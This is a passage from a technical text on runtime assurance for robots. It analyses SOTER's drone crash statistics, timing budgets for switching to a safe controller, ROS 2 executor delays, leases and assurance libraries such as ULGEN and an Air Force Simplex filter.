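These times also suggest that the safe controller was in charge for about half the flight. If each controller kept its average pace, the advanced controller flew about 71% of the course in 7 seconds, and the safe controller flew the remaining 29% in another 7. The course has sharp corners close to obstacles, and a mission with more open space would need the safe controller less.

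In the simulated city, the safe controller took over at two places on one of the plotted flights, pushed the drone back into φ_safer and returned control to the advanced controller. At a third place, the drone strayed visibly from its planned path, but the decision module left the advanced controller in charge because the drone was far enough from any building. A monitor that checked only whether the drone was following its plan would have intervened there unnecessarily.

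In a further experiment, the advanced controller was a planner that explored a walled area without a map, flying to ten goal points in turn. When the drone came too close to a wall, the safe controller flew it back to a known area in the middle, and exploration resumed. Without a map, the decision module could not use a reachable set computed in advance, so it applied a simpler test of whether the drone could reach a wall within 2Δ at its top speed.

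Desai and colleagues call this test more conservative than the reachability calculation, and it is fast enough to run in flight. But it has no separate allowance for braking. Suppose a drone has a top speed of 4 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and uses a Δ of 0.1 seconds. The test triggers 0.8 metres from the wall, but the drone needs 1.6 metres to stop from top speed. The developer therefore has to choose a Δ long enough to cover both braking and the delay before the safe controller acts.

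### Battery

The battery module's advanced controller passes along the current motion plan. The drone lands when b − c < L, where b is the current charge, c is the most charge the drone could use within 2Δ, and L is the charge needed to land from its greatest height. L is larger than necessary when the drone is flying low, but a developer can calculate it once before the flight.

With Δ at 0.1 seconds, c is tiny. A drone that empties its battery in 15 minutes of steady flight uses about 0.02% of its charge in 0.2 seconds, and even a drain several times faster would hardly matter. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from L. The module also tolerates delay well, because starting the landing a second late uses only roughly an extra 0.1% of the charge.

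In the simulated test, the module landed the drone safely after the charge had fallen to about 30%. The mock battery sensor's reading only went down, so the run tested the landing rule but not the return of control to the advanced controller, which happens when the charge rises above 85%.

A video from Drona, the wider robot-programming project that includes SOTER, shows a fuller cycle of surveillance and charging. Numbered white cards mark five surveillance points and a charging point, and the experimenters set the battery to run out after three surveillance points. The drone always returned to the charging point before visiting a fourth, and sometimes earlier.

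### Planner

The motion planner used RRT\*, an algorithm that grows a tree of possible paths by sampling random points and reroutes branches as it finds shorter routes. The implementation came from the Open Motion Planning Library, a widely used third-party package. Desai and colleagues put bugs into this implementation so that some of its plans ran through obstacles.

In the first version of the experiment, a rule on the topic that carries the plans prohibited any plan that would collide with an obstacle. SOTER blocked every message that broke the rule, so the bad plans never reached the motion controller and the drone stayed safe. The choice of bugs matters less here than in a test of the planner itself, because the rule applies to the finished plan and SOTER blocks any colliding path, whichever bug produced it.

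The planner check is the easiest of the three because it only compares a list of line segments with a map, whereas the decision module for motion control has to predict where a moving drone could go. The planner check still has to require some clearance. The safe controller can stray 31 centimetres from its path, so a drone following a plan that passes 20 centimetres from a wall could hit it. If the planner kept producing bad plans, blocking them would keep the drone safe but leave it without a new route.

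### The 104-hour simulation

In the 104-hour run, the drone flew between randomly chosen surveillance points in the simulated city with all three components protected. It covered about 1,505 kilometres, an average of 4 metres per second. Desai and colleagues counted 109 takeovers in which a safe controller avoided a potential failure, and 34 crashes. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

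That is one crash every 44 kilometres, or roughly every three hours. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 32 to 64 kilometres per crash.

The number of takeovers that failed depends on whether the 109 include the crashes.

| Reading of the counts | Takeovers in total | Successful | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 34 crashes are additional to the 109 | 143 | 109 | 34 | 24% |
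| The 34 crashes are among the 109 | 109 | 75 | 34 | 31% |

The first reading fits the wording better, because a takeover that ends in a crash did not avoid a failure. On either reading, the safe controller failed at least about a quarter of the time when the drone depended on it.

Even this figure may overstate how well the takeovers worked. The decision module switches if any sequence of commands could cause a collision, so some of the successful takeovers probably interrupted an advanced controller that was about to turn away by itself. If half of the 109 successful takeovers were unnecessary and all 34 crashes followed from real danger, 38% of the necessary takeovers would have failed.

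The 96% figure is good evidence that the modules interfere little with an ordinary patrol. The estimate for the four-point course was much lower, at one half, which suggests that how much they interfere depends heavily on how close the mission goes to obstacles.

### The missing comparison

Desai and colleagues report no run of similar length with the modules switched off, so the number of crashes SOTER prevented is unknown. On the first reading, if every successful takeover averted a crash, an unprotected drone would have crashed 143 times, about once every 10.5 kilometres, and the modules prevented three quarters of those crashes. If most of the takeovers were false alarms, they prevented far fewer.

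The modules could even have caused some of the crashes. After a switch, the last command stays in effect until the safe controller steps, so an advanced controller that was about to correct the drone's course can no longer do so. The published counts can't rule this out, but a run over the same surveillance points without the modules would have mostly shown whether it happened.

The unprotected flights around the four points show that the danger exists on a demanding course, but they are weak evidence of how often it arises during a patrol.

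### Why the theorem did not prevent the crashes

According to Desai and colleagues, all 34 crashes had the same cause. The decision module switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not schedule it in time for the drone to recover.

The theorem assumes that the safe controller steps within Δ of a switch. In the experiments, SOTER scheduled steps with the timers of an ordinary operating system, which do not guarantee that a step runs on time. The compiler could not detect late steps, since the periods in the source code were correct. Desai and colleagues left real-time operating systems to future work.

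Judging by the settings from the motion-control tests, the safe controller must have missed about five steps in a row before the guarantee lapsed, since it was due every 10 milliseconds and Δ was at least 50 milliseconds. With the sample declaration's values of 60 and 150 milliseconds, two missed steps can be enough.

The crashes are therefore consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover cases where the safe controller fails to run. This means the theorem alone can't assure someone that a drone will fly safely. The proof handles the difficult part, an unverified controller that may issue any command, but it relies on an assumption about the computer that takes up one line of the formal model. The drone crashed because that assumption didn't hold.

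Similar crashes could also have happened if φ_safe left the drone no room to brake, which is how the published description defines it if taken literally. Telling the two causes apart requires a record of when the safe controller actually ran.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues' later test on a two-wheeled robot supports the scheduling explanation. Their SOTER program failed only when it ran on two threads, with everything else unchanged, so a badly chosen safe set cannot explain the failures.

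Nearly all of the crashes were most plausibly collisions during a late takeover from the motion controller. A drone flying at 4 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay matters. The battery module is an unlikely source, because such a delay hardly affects it.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the 104-hour run. In 2020, Shivakumar and colleagues rebuilt SOTER on ROS and tried it in two simpler settings, one with a simulated drone inside four walls and the other with two TurtleBot3 ground robots moving between random points on a grid with fixed obstacles. They showed that the switching worked, but they reported no crash counts or long test campaign, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 2019 numbers.

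The braking test by Yalcinkaya and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication, but it used a different robot and a much simpler task. They also describe SOTER's timing as a program that waits in a loop, whereas Desai and colleagues say they used operating-system timers. The 82% failure rate on two threads may therefore partly reflect a different implementation, and it is not a reliable estimate of how often the 2019 drone software would fail.

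Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested the safety of their own framework, ULGEN, more searchingly than a random patrol would. The advanced controller ignored its instructions and, at each step, turned left with a probability of 20% or drove forward. A search program then looked for starting positions of the robot and its charger that would make the battery run out. It found none in 100 simulations, which amounted to more than five hours of testing. The test used a slow ground robot and a newer framework, and five hours is short compared with 104. At the 2019 drone's rate of one crash every three hours, however, five hours of testing would produce one or two crashes on average.

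## How quickly the safe controller must take over

All 34 crashes in the long simulation happened because the safe controller ran too late. SOTER's look-ahead determines how late the safe controller may run. The look-ahead has to cover every delay between a measurement and the safe controller's first command, including several that the theorem does not account for.

### A time budget for one handover

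Suppose the decision module checks the robot's state, finds it safe and leaves the advanced controller in charge. That result holds for 2Δ from the moment the sensors measured the state. If the next check fails, the safe controller's first command has to reach the motors before the 2Δ run out. Six delays use up the time:

| Delay | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the measurement behind the successful check | a | 20 ms |
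| Lateness of the next check | j | 10 ms |
| Computation in the decision module | c_d | 25 ms |
| Messages between the decision and the motors | m | 10 ms |
| Longest gap between two steps of the safe controller | p | 60 ms |
| Computation in the safe controller | c_s | 5 ms |

The next check is due Δ after the successful one, so the handover is in time if

Δ + j + c_d + m + p + c_s ≤ 2Δ − a

which simplifies to

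a + j + c_d + m + p + c_s ≤ Δ

SOTER's sample module, `SafeMotionPrimitive`, has a Δ of 150 ms and a safe controller that steps every 60 ms. That leaves 90 ms for the other five delays. The illustrative figures for those delays add up to 70 ms, so this handover would have 20 ms to spare.

SOTER's condition P1a requires only that p be at most Δ. A safe controller with a 150 ms period would therefore compile, but it would leave no time for anything else.

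A developer whose delays do not fit within Δ can lengthen it, but the robot must then switch to the safe controller earlier. For the example robot that approaches a wall at 2 m/s, raising Δ from 150 to 160 ms moves the switching point about 8 cm further from the wall. Running the safe controller every 10 ms instead of every 60 ms frees 50 ms without moving the switching point. ULGEN eliminates the wait p by running the chosen controller in the same step as the decision.

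The age of a measurement has to be counted from the measurement itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that counting from the message's arrival leaves out the camera's exposure, the transport and any wait in a queue, which makes the age easy to underestimate. If the sensor and the decision module use different clocks, the developer also has to add the largest possible error between the clocks.

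In SOTER's formal model, five of the six delays are zero. Steps take no time, messages appear at once and every node steps exactly at the times in its calendar, so only p remains. But the running program relied on ordinary operating-system timers, which limit none of these delays. Applying the theorem to a real robot requires an upper limit for each delay. Testing alone rarely provides one because, as *Physical AI* points out, the longest delay in a finite test may not be the longest possible.

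### How a ROS 2 executor delays a callback

SOTER's drone code ran in its own runtime system. For a safe controller built as an ordinary ROS 2 node, the executor is a further source of delay. Developers write a node's code as callbacks, functions that run when a timer fires or a message arrives, and the executor decides which callback runs next.

*A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how ROS 2's default, single-threaded executor works. At a polling point, the executor collects the callbacks that are ready, at most one instance of each. It then runs them one after another, timers first, without interrupting any of them. Callbacks that become ready in the meantime wait for the next polling point, which comes only when the executor has finished everything it collected.

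Suppose one executor runs an image callback that takes 40 ms, a map callback that takes 70 ms, and a safe controller with a 60 ms timer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The safe controller runs on time. |
| 50 ms | An image and a map update arrive. The executor collects both and starts the image callback. |
| 60 ms | The safe controller is due, but the executor has not collected it. |
| 90 ms | The image callback ends and the map callback starts. |
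| 120 ms | The safe controller is due again. |
| 160 ms | The map callback ends. The executor polls and runs the safe controller once. |

The safe controller's step runs 100 ms late, and the executor skips the step due at 120 ms. The gap p grows from 60 to 160 ms, which is longer than Δ even without counting any other delay. Nothing in the example malfunctioned, and the timer had the highest priority throughout.

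ROS 2 also has a multi-threaded executor, but using it does not automatically solve the problem. By default, it never runs two callbacks of the same node at once, so the safe controller still has to wait if its node also processes maps. Casini and colleagues also report configurations in which this executor can repeatedly postpone a low-priority callback because high-priority work keeps arriving first.

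The rules also differ between releases. Up to Dashing (2019), timers did not have to wait for a polling point. The behaviour in the example applies to releases from Foxy (2020) to Iron. The developers of the later Jazzy release have moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival. An upgrade can therefore invalidate a timing argument even if the robot's code stays the same.

Message queues can also make measurements older. A subscriber reads the oldest message in its queue, and the default executor lets it read only one per round. With a new position every 10 ms, a queue that holds ten, and executor rounds longer than 100 ms, the decision module works with a position about 100 ms old, which is more than the 90 ms available for all five delays. A queue that holds only the latest message avoids this.

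### What analysis can bound

Response-time analysis calculates an upper limit on delays before the robot runs. The first such analysis for ROS 2, which Casini and other researchers published in 2019, takes three kinds of input:

- the longest time each callback can run;
- the largest number of times each callback can become ready in any interval of a given length;
- the least processor time that the operating system gives the executor in any such interval.

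The analysis then finds the worst case in which callbacks coincide and uses it to derive an upper limit on how long a whole chain of them can take. For a handover, the relevant chain runs from the sensor through the decision module and the safe controller to the motors. Some later analyses calculate the maximum reaction time, the longest time from an outside event to the system's response, which is close to the figure needed for the time budget.

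Few analyses cover the whole time budget. Casini and colleagues compare ten analytical methods, and only three account for both message delays and the operating system. All three apply to the single-threaded executor, and one uses measured running times instead of proven limits.

SOTER's theorem treats the advanced controller as a black box, but a response-time analysis requires the longest running time of every callback that shares the executor. Nobody knows that time for an unverified planner, which might even enter an endless loop. On a single-threaded executor, such a loop would also stop the decision module and the safe controller. The advanced controller therefore needs a separate thread, or preferably a separate process, and the operating system has to reserve processor time for the trusted components.

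Model checking is another way to find the worst case. Casini and colleagues describe templates by Dust and other researchers that represent ROS 2 callbacks, message channels and executors as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The model checker UPPAAL explores every state the model can reach and can confirm that a callback never waits longer than a given time or that a message buffer never overflows. If a property fails, UPPAAL shows the developer the sequence of events that leads to the failure. Later templates also cover the multi-threaded executor and an operating system that reserves processor time for it.

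Both methods calculate the limit from a model of the software, so the limit no longer applies if a callback runs longer than the developer specified or the installed release schedules callbacks differently from the model.

### Faster executors and real-time operating systems

Changing the executor can shorten the worst-case delay. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (Teper, Bell and colleagues, 2024) modifies the events executor, an alternative executor that became part of ROS 2 in 2023. The events executor selects the next callback each time one finishes, and the modified version selects by priority. A high-priority callback then waits for at most one lower-priority callback, and decades of scheduling theory can be applied to ROS 2.

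In the example, the safe controller would wait up to 70 ms if a map callback had just started. The gap p could then reach 130 ms. That fits within a Δ of 150 ms, but it leaves only 20 ms for other delays that need 70 ms. To meet the budget, the safe controller has to be able to interrupt the map callback.

Some newer executors let one callback interrupt another. Casini and colleagues describe one by Wilson and other researchers that gives each callback its own thread and lets Linux interrupt a thread to run another with an earlier deadline. It uses `SCHED_DEADLINE`, a Linux scheduling mode that gives a thread a set amount of processor time in every period. With *ROS-Llama*, also in the survey, the developer specifies a latency goal for each important chain and a policy for setting priorities during a temporary overload. The tool then estimates running times while the robot operates and adjusts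 the processor time it reserves. This suits software whose running times are unknown, but the estimates are based on past behaviour, so they are weaker than a limit that always holds.

Research executors can also become outdated quickly. Casini and colleagues found in October 2025 that the public code for PiCAS, an influential priority-based executor, had last changed in February 2023 and targeted a ROS 2 release from 2019.

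A real-time operating system limits how long a ready thread waits for the processor. Desai and colleagues expected one to prevent SOTER's crashes, which is plausible because SOTER's runtime depended directly on operating-system timers. It would not help the safe controller in the ROS 2 example, because the executor's thread always had the processor and used it to process images and maps. A ROS 2 robot needs both an operating system that runs the right thread on time and an executor that runs the right callback in that thread.

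### Deterministic execution with Lingua Franca

A ROS 2 program may execute its callbacks in a different order on each run, even with the same inputs. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes this variation by replacing the ROS 2 executor with the runtime of Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating concurrent programs.

Every event in Lingua Franca has a logical timestamp, and the runtime handles events in timestamp order. If two events reach the same component with the same timestamp, an order fixed in the program determines which one the component handles first. The same timestamped inputs therefore always produce the same order of events, however long each callback takes. Developers can also assign a logical delay to a connection to represent the time it takes to run a computation and deliver its message.

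The conversion tool reads a ROS 2 application's source code, launch files and build information and generates a matching Lingua Franca program. That program calls the original callbacks unchanged. Their data still travel over DDS, while Lingua Franca sends small extra events that control the order.

Teper and colleagues tested the tool on the Autoware reference system, a synthetic benchmark with 24 nodes that imitates the software of a self-driving car. They ran it 20 times for 60 seconds with each runtime and measured the latency from a laser scan to the resulting control signal. They also recorded the order of callbacks in the planning node.

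| Measurement | Default ROS 2 | Lingua Franca |
|---|---|---|
| Callback pairs whose order shifted by more than 10 percentage points between runs | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mean latency of a run, without the first 5 s | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
| Longest latency, without the first 5 s | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |
| Longest latency, including the first 5 s | 1,455.1 ms | 102.1 ms |

After startup, Lingua Franca did not reduce the longest latency, and it increased the average. The planner reads the laser data only when its own 100 ms timer fires. In default ROS 2, the wait depends on when the two nodes started, so it changes from run to run. Lingua Franca aligns the timers, which in this system makes the data wait almost a full period every time.

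A time budget depends on the longest delay, so the main benefit of Lingua Franca is that one test run is a good guide to the others. With default ROS 2, an engineer who tested a run with a mean latency of 2.8 ms could easily choose a Δ that is far too short for the next start. Default ROS 2 also needed up to 1.5 seconds for a signal during start-up, while its nodes were still finding each other, so a robot should stand still until they have finished.

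In a smaller test, two messages travelled along parallel paths whose computing times varied randomly. Default ROS 2 handled the first path's message first in 49% of cases, while Lingua Franca did so every time. Without a logical delay, the median latency was about 10 ms with a standard deviation of 2.4 ms. A total logical delay of 25 ms raised the median to about 27 ms and cut the standard deviation to less than 0.1 ms.

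Running callbacks in a fixed order does not guarantee that they finish on time. If they take too long, logical time falls behind real time and the correct commands arrive late. Lingua Franca can detect a late message and run code written for that case, and this code could start the safe controller.

An advanced controller that hangs is more dangerous. Teper and colleagues exclude callbacks that block while they wait for a service, because one such callback stops logical time and stalls the whole system. An unverified controller in an endless loop would presumably also stall the system, including the decision module. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep the advanced controller outside the part of the program that Lingua Franca controls.

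The tool also accepts only one publisher per topic, because messages from two publishers arrive in an unpredictable order. SOTER's condition P1b requires both controllers to publish on the same topics. An RTA module would therefore need a separate topic for each controller and a node that forwards the selected command.

### The decision has a deadline too

The time the decision module needs, c_d, depends on how it checks the robot's state. With a fixed map, SOTER's drone could check whether its state was in a set that the developers had computed before the flight. When obstacles move, the decision module has to calculate reachable sets as the robot moves, and this calculation must produce a usable answer by its own deadline.

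Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested such a calculation on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale race car that runs ROS. Every 50 ms, the decision module calculated where the car could be during the next second if the advanced controller's proposed command stayed the same. It had 25 ms for each calculation. Musau and colleagues chose the one-second horizon because the car could stop within that time from speeds below 1.5 m/s.

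The algorithm covers the car's possible positions with rectangular boxes. It first calculates ten boxes, each covering a tenth of a second. If time remains, it halves the time steps and recalculates with twice as many boxes, which gives a more precise result. Every result includes all the positions that the model allows, so stopping early may cause a false alarm but cannot miss a collision that the model predicts.

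If the boxes touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the safe controller took over. The advanced controller regained control only after its proposed commands had been safe for 1.5 seconds. This test assumes that the command stays constant, which SOTER's look-ahead does not. It therefore interferes less, but the decision module has to check every new command.

Musau and colleagues tested three advanced controllers. One followed the centre line of the track. Another, the disparity extender, steered towards the largest gap and had won an F1/10 race in 2019. The third was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned by imitating a path-following controller. Each drove 60 simulated one-minute runs without the safety mechanism and 60 with it, at three speeds, with different numbers of other cars and with or without obstacles. The number of runs with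 a collision follows from the percentages in their results:

| Advanced controller | Without switching | With switching |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

Over all the runs, collisions fell from 81 to 22. Musau and colleagues write that collisions became less frequent for all three controllers, but their figures show an increase for the disparity extender. All ten of its collisions with switching happened at the lowest speed, in settings where it had not collided without switching, so the switching apparently caused them.

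The fallback was a cautious version of the disparity extender that drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped when an obstacle came within half a metre. It may well be responsible for the remaining collisions, because nobody had verified that it met SOTER's condition P2a, which requires the safe controller to keep the robot safe from every safe state. The experiment therefore tests the switching rule and can't show what a complete RTA module would achieve. In later runs, a longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions but kept the fallback in charge for much more of the time.

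The software sometimes missed its 25 ms target. On the car's own computer, at 1 m/s, the average calculation took 9.4 ms. The longest calculation in each one-minute run averaged 31.6 ms, with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms, so some must have taken considerably longer. About 0.03% of the calculations missed the deadline, compared with almost 3% on a laptop that ran the simulations. Musau and colleagues accepted some misses in return for more precise boxes, and they used ordinary Linux without real-time scheduling.

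If a check misses its deadline, the decision module can treat it as failed and switch to the safe controller. Frequent misses would then slow the robot but not make it unsafe. The switch itself must not depend on the late calculation.

Uncertainty about the car also reduced the time the neural network was in charge. Its share was 80% when Musau and colleagues assumed that the parameters in their model of the car were exact, and 56% when they assumed an uncertainty of 25%. An old measurement has a similar effect if the calculation has to start from every position the car might have reached since it was taken.

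The study is four years old, and ROS 2 developers now have better tools for reserving processor time. These tools would prevent delays from competing threads but would not shorten the calculation itself, so simpler switching rules remain attractive on small computers.

### Authority that expires

SOTER's advanced controller stays in control until the decision module removes it. If the module crashes or stalls first, its flag doesn't change and the advanced controller keeps control indefinitely. A safer design gives the advanced controller a lease, which is permission for a limited time. A component close to the motors, the gate, accepts the controller's commands only until the lease expires, then starts the fallback without waiting for an instruction.

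*Physical AI* lets the monitor renew the lease only after it has completed a full monitoring cycle with valid data. New output from the advanced controller does not renew the lease. A separate thread's regular reports that the monitor is still running do not renew it either, because the thread can keep sending them after monitoring has stalled. PX4's sign-of-life messages have this weakness.

The time budget determines how long a lease can last. A successful check of `SafeMotionPrimitive` covers 300 ms from the measurement. With the example figures, the safe controller may need 75 ms of that to reach its next step, compute a command and send it, so the lease must expire within 225 ms of the measurement. A renewal with only normal delays can arrive as late as 215 ms after the measurement. An expiry time between 215 and 225 ms therefore allows for normal delays and still starts the safe controller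 in time.

With a lease, the guarantee no longer depends on the decision module running within the time budget. If the module is late, crashes or disconnects, the only result is an unnecessary switch to the safe controller. Leases are especially useful when the monitor runs on another computer, where a network failure would otherwise leave the robot under the advanced controller without monitoring.

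Leases would probably not have prevented SOTER's 34 crashes. When a lease expires, the advanced controller loses its authority, but the safe controller still has to take over on time.

Old messages are another problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software agents rather than robots, gives the example of a process that pauses when memory runs short and resumes after its lease has expired.

 

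Such a process may still send a command or a renewal as if it had authority. The gate therefore has to reject messages from earlier periods of authority, and it can recognise them if the period number increases with every change of control. *Physical AI* also suggests that the gate send a challenge that the monitor must answer within a set time, so that a delayed answer cannot start a new lease.

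The gate needs to time leases with the computer's steady clock, because ROS time can follow a simulator and stop when the simulator stops. Relying on the deadline setting of ROS 2's message transport is also risky. DDS can report that messages have stopped, but it does not stop a motor. The Zenoh transport in the Jazzy release does not implement this setting, so a lease that depends on it could stop working after a change of transport.

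The fallback must also suit what the robot is doing when the lease expires. A moving base can brake, but a gripper may have to keep holding its load, and an arm that loses all power may fall. *RegenHarness* (2026), which describes control software for robot agents, uses leases to reserve parts of a robot and states that a lease is not a physical emergency stop. If the gate, the safe controller and the advanced controller share one computer, a power failure or an operating system crash can disable all three. Protecting against these faults requires separate hardware that can bring the robot to a safe state by itself.

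## Languages and libraries for writing assurance modules

A developer who builds an RTA module by hand has to write the switching logic, connect both controllers to it and get the timing right. Several research groups have built languages and libraries that automate part of this work. SOTER's compiler generates the decision module from a short declaration. SOTER on ROS brought the approach to ROS in 2020, and ULGEN followed in 2023 with a larger language. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a Python library instead. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) describes how the library builds a safety filter from a few mathematical functions. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that compares switching rules by running them in simulation.

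| Tool | What the developer writes | What the tool supplies | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | Two controllers, Δ and two tests on the robot's state | The decision module and the connecting code | P2a, P2b and P3 |
| SOTER on ROS | A task planner, the decision logic, and C++ functions for monitors and controllers | A reusable motion planner and plan executor, and the build into a ROS program | P2a, P2b, P3 and the time between decisions |
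| ULGEN | Controllers, a switching function, and the number of steps between decisions | The scheduling of decisions, message priorities and executable C code | Safety, recovery and the advanced controller's region |
| Air Force library | Constraints, a model of the motion and, for some filters, a backup controller | The filter and all the derivatives it needs | Whether the robot can always obey the constraints, and whether the model is accurate |
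| RTAEval | A scenario and a switching rule | Simulation, recording and metrics | Every case outside the simulated scenarios |

None of these tools checks the safe controller against the robot's physics, so all of them would accept a controller that drives the robot into a wall.

### SOTER on ROS

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote SOTER on ROS in P, a language for programs made up of state machines. Each machine has a queue of incoming events, and machines interact only by sending each other events. In the drone example, a task passes through the machines like this:

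1. The task planner sends a list of destinations to the robot machine.
2. The robot machine forwards them to the motion planner.
3. The motion planner calls the Open Motion Planning Library, which returns a series of waypoints for one destination.
4. The plan executor works through the waypoints. At each one, it consults the decision module and calls either the advanced or the safe controller.
5. When the plan is finished, the plan executor notifies the motion planner, which starts on the next destination.

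The motion planner and the plan executor are RTA modules. Their controllers and monitors are C++ functions that the P code calls, so a developer can replace a controller without changing the state machines. The P compiler translates the state machines into C++. Catkin, the ROS 1 build system, then combines the generated code with the developer's functions into a ROS executable.

Most of the software stack is reusable, but for a new application the developer writes a task planner, the decision logic and the C++ functions. This is more work than in the original SOTER. Shivakumar and colleagues describe no automatic check of SOTER's conditions. P's testing tools can find errors in the exchange of events, but they don't model the robot's motion.

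In the first case study, the simulated drone visited locations on a 5×5 grid inside four walls. Its motion planner had no map of the walls and placed some waypoints very close to them, so the decision module had to detect these by checking the next Δ waypoints.

In the second case study, the two TurtleBot3 ground robots each had their own planner and plan executor. One decision module combined three monitors:

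| Monitor | When it intervenes | What the safe controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Both robots are about to visit the same place | Makes one robot wait until the other has arrived |
| Boundary | The next Δ waypoints lead out of the grid | Abandons the plan and skips to the next destination |
| Battery | The charge is too low for the next Δ waypoints | Drives the robot to its charging station |

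If several monitors report danger at once, the collision monitor has the highest priority and the battery monitor the lowest. The programmer sets this order by hand, and the framework does not prove that the order keeps the robots safe.

Taken literally, the battery rule is too weak. Suppose Δ is 2 and a robot has enough charge for three waypoints, but its charging station is five waypoints away. The robot passes the check even though it can no longer reach the station. The original SOTER avoided this problem for its drone by always reserving enough charge to land.

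The collision rule has a timing problem because the two robots run independently. One may reach its third waypoint while the other is still on its way to its first. If Δ is 1, comparing their next waypoints would not detect a collision between them.

Shivakumar and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the modules keep the robots safe, but they report very few measurements. They do not give the number of runs, the number of collisions with and without the modules, or what share of the time each controller was active. They call the drone's decision module "near instantaneous" without timing it, and they do not measure how much work the framework adds to an ordinary ROS program.

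### When Δ counts waypoints

SOTER's theorem does not cover a check of waypoints because the drone can stray from its plan. There is also no time limit between decisions, because the decision module runs once per step of the plan instead of at the fixed period P1a requires. A drone that flies one-metre steps at half a metre per second goes two seconds without a check. If its advanced controller starts circling and never reaches the next waypoint, the decision module may never run again.

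ULGEN's theorem fits better because its developers, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, schedule decisions by the number of times a controller has executed. In their sample program, both controllers of the plan executor run every 16 milliseconds. The decision module runs after every 10 executions of the advanced controller (160 milliseconds) and every 50 of the safe one (800 milliseconds). A module can also run whenever a certain event arrives instead of on a timetable. The theorem requires that, from any state where the advanced controller may start, no controller can take the robot out of its operating region before the next decision.

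If flying to one waypoint counts as one execution, the drone's module has the right form for this theorem. But ULGEN's definition treats an execution as a single jump from one state to the next, so a drone that hit a wall halfway and still ended its step at a safe waypoint would satisfy the condition. The developer would also have to limit where a single step can take the drone, since the condition allows for any controller.

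A tracking controller with a proven limit on its error would solve both problems. FaSTrack's limit for SOTER's drone was 31 centimetres. If the decision module rejected every path segment that came within 31 centimetres of a wall, the drone could not hit a wall between waypoints. This would work only if the tracking controller flew every segment, including those the advanced controller flies now.

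ULGEN also halved the length of the program for the braking robot that exposed SOTER's scheduling problem, from 100 lines in SOTER to 50. The compiler turned those 50 lines into about 1,000 lines of C. Yalcinkaya and colleagues also tested ULGEN on a real Kobuki, a small wheeled robot, which had to drive three laps without straying more than 40 centimetres from its ideal path. The robot exceeded this limit under the advanced controller alone. With ULGEN, it stayed within the limit and finished sooner than under the safe controller alone.

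In *Safe-ROS* (2025), the developer programs the safe part as an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, a style that suits formal verification. In the paper's example, the agent keeps a wheeled inspection robot at a safe distance from obstacles. The parts of ROS that carry messages between nodes remain unverified.

### The Air Force library

Every module in the Air Force library has the same interface. It takes the system's current state and the advanced controller's proposed command, and it returns the command the system should carry out. Commands are lists of numbers. The state can be any Python object, as long as the developer supplies code to convert it into a list of numbers. A developer can wrap any algorithm in this interface, including one written by hand.

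The library also has ready-made filters. The developer supplies up to three parts:

- *Constraints* are functions h of the state x, and the system is safe as long as h(x) ≥ 0 for each one.
- *The dynamics model* predicts how the state changes under a given command.
- *The backup controller*, the library's name for the safe controller, takes the system to a state where it can remain safe.

The robot that drives towards a wall shows how one constraint becomes a working Simplex filter. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at b = 4 m/s², and the filter runs every dt = 0.1 s. In outline, and with simplified names, the developer writes three functions:

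```
def h(x):                       # constraint: room to stop
    d, v = x
    return d - v**2 / (2*b)

def next_state(x, a):           # dynamics model
    d, v = x
    return (d - v*dt - a*dt**2/2, v + a*dt)

def backup(x):                  # backup controller
    return -b
```

The library supplies the filter, which amounts to this:

```
def simplex_filter(x, a_desired):
    if h(next_state(x, a_desired)) >= 0:
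        return a_desired
    return backup(x)
```

The outline leaves out the moment when the robot comes to rest, where the dynamics model has to hold the speed at zero.

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the robot would be 0.21 m closer to the wall and moving at 2.2 m/s, so it would need another 0.605 m to stop. The filter therefore passes the command on if the robot is at least 0.815 m from the wall. It would pass on a command to coast at 0.70 m or more, and a command to brake fully at 0.50 m or more. SOTER, with Δ set to a tenth of a second, would switch at 1.16 m whatever the advanced controller commanded.

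The filter can check just one step ahead because it substitutes the backup command immediately, whereas in SOTER the safe controller might not act until one period after the switch. The backup command, full braking, keeps h constant, so it is acceptable whenever h is at least zero. A real filter needs an extra margin for the time it takes to measure the state, run the calculation and send the command.

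Like SOTER's φ_safe, h has to leave the robot room to stop. With h(x) = d, the filter would let a robot moving at 2 m/s accelerate when it is only 22 cm away.

The library's *implicit* Simplex filter avoids this mistake. The developer only states that d must not fall below zero, and the filter simulates the backup controller from the predicted state to check that the robot stops in time. For the example command, this gives the same threshold of 0.815 m. The implicit filter needs more computation at every step, and its simulation must cover the time the robot takes to stop, which is 0.55 seconds from 2.2 m/s.

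### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

The library also offers the active set invariance filter, which chooses the safe command closest to the one the advanced controller wanted. It requires

ḣ(x) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

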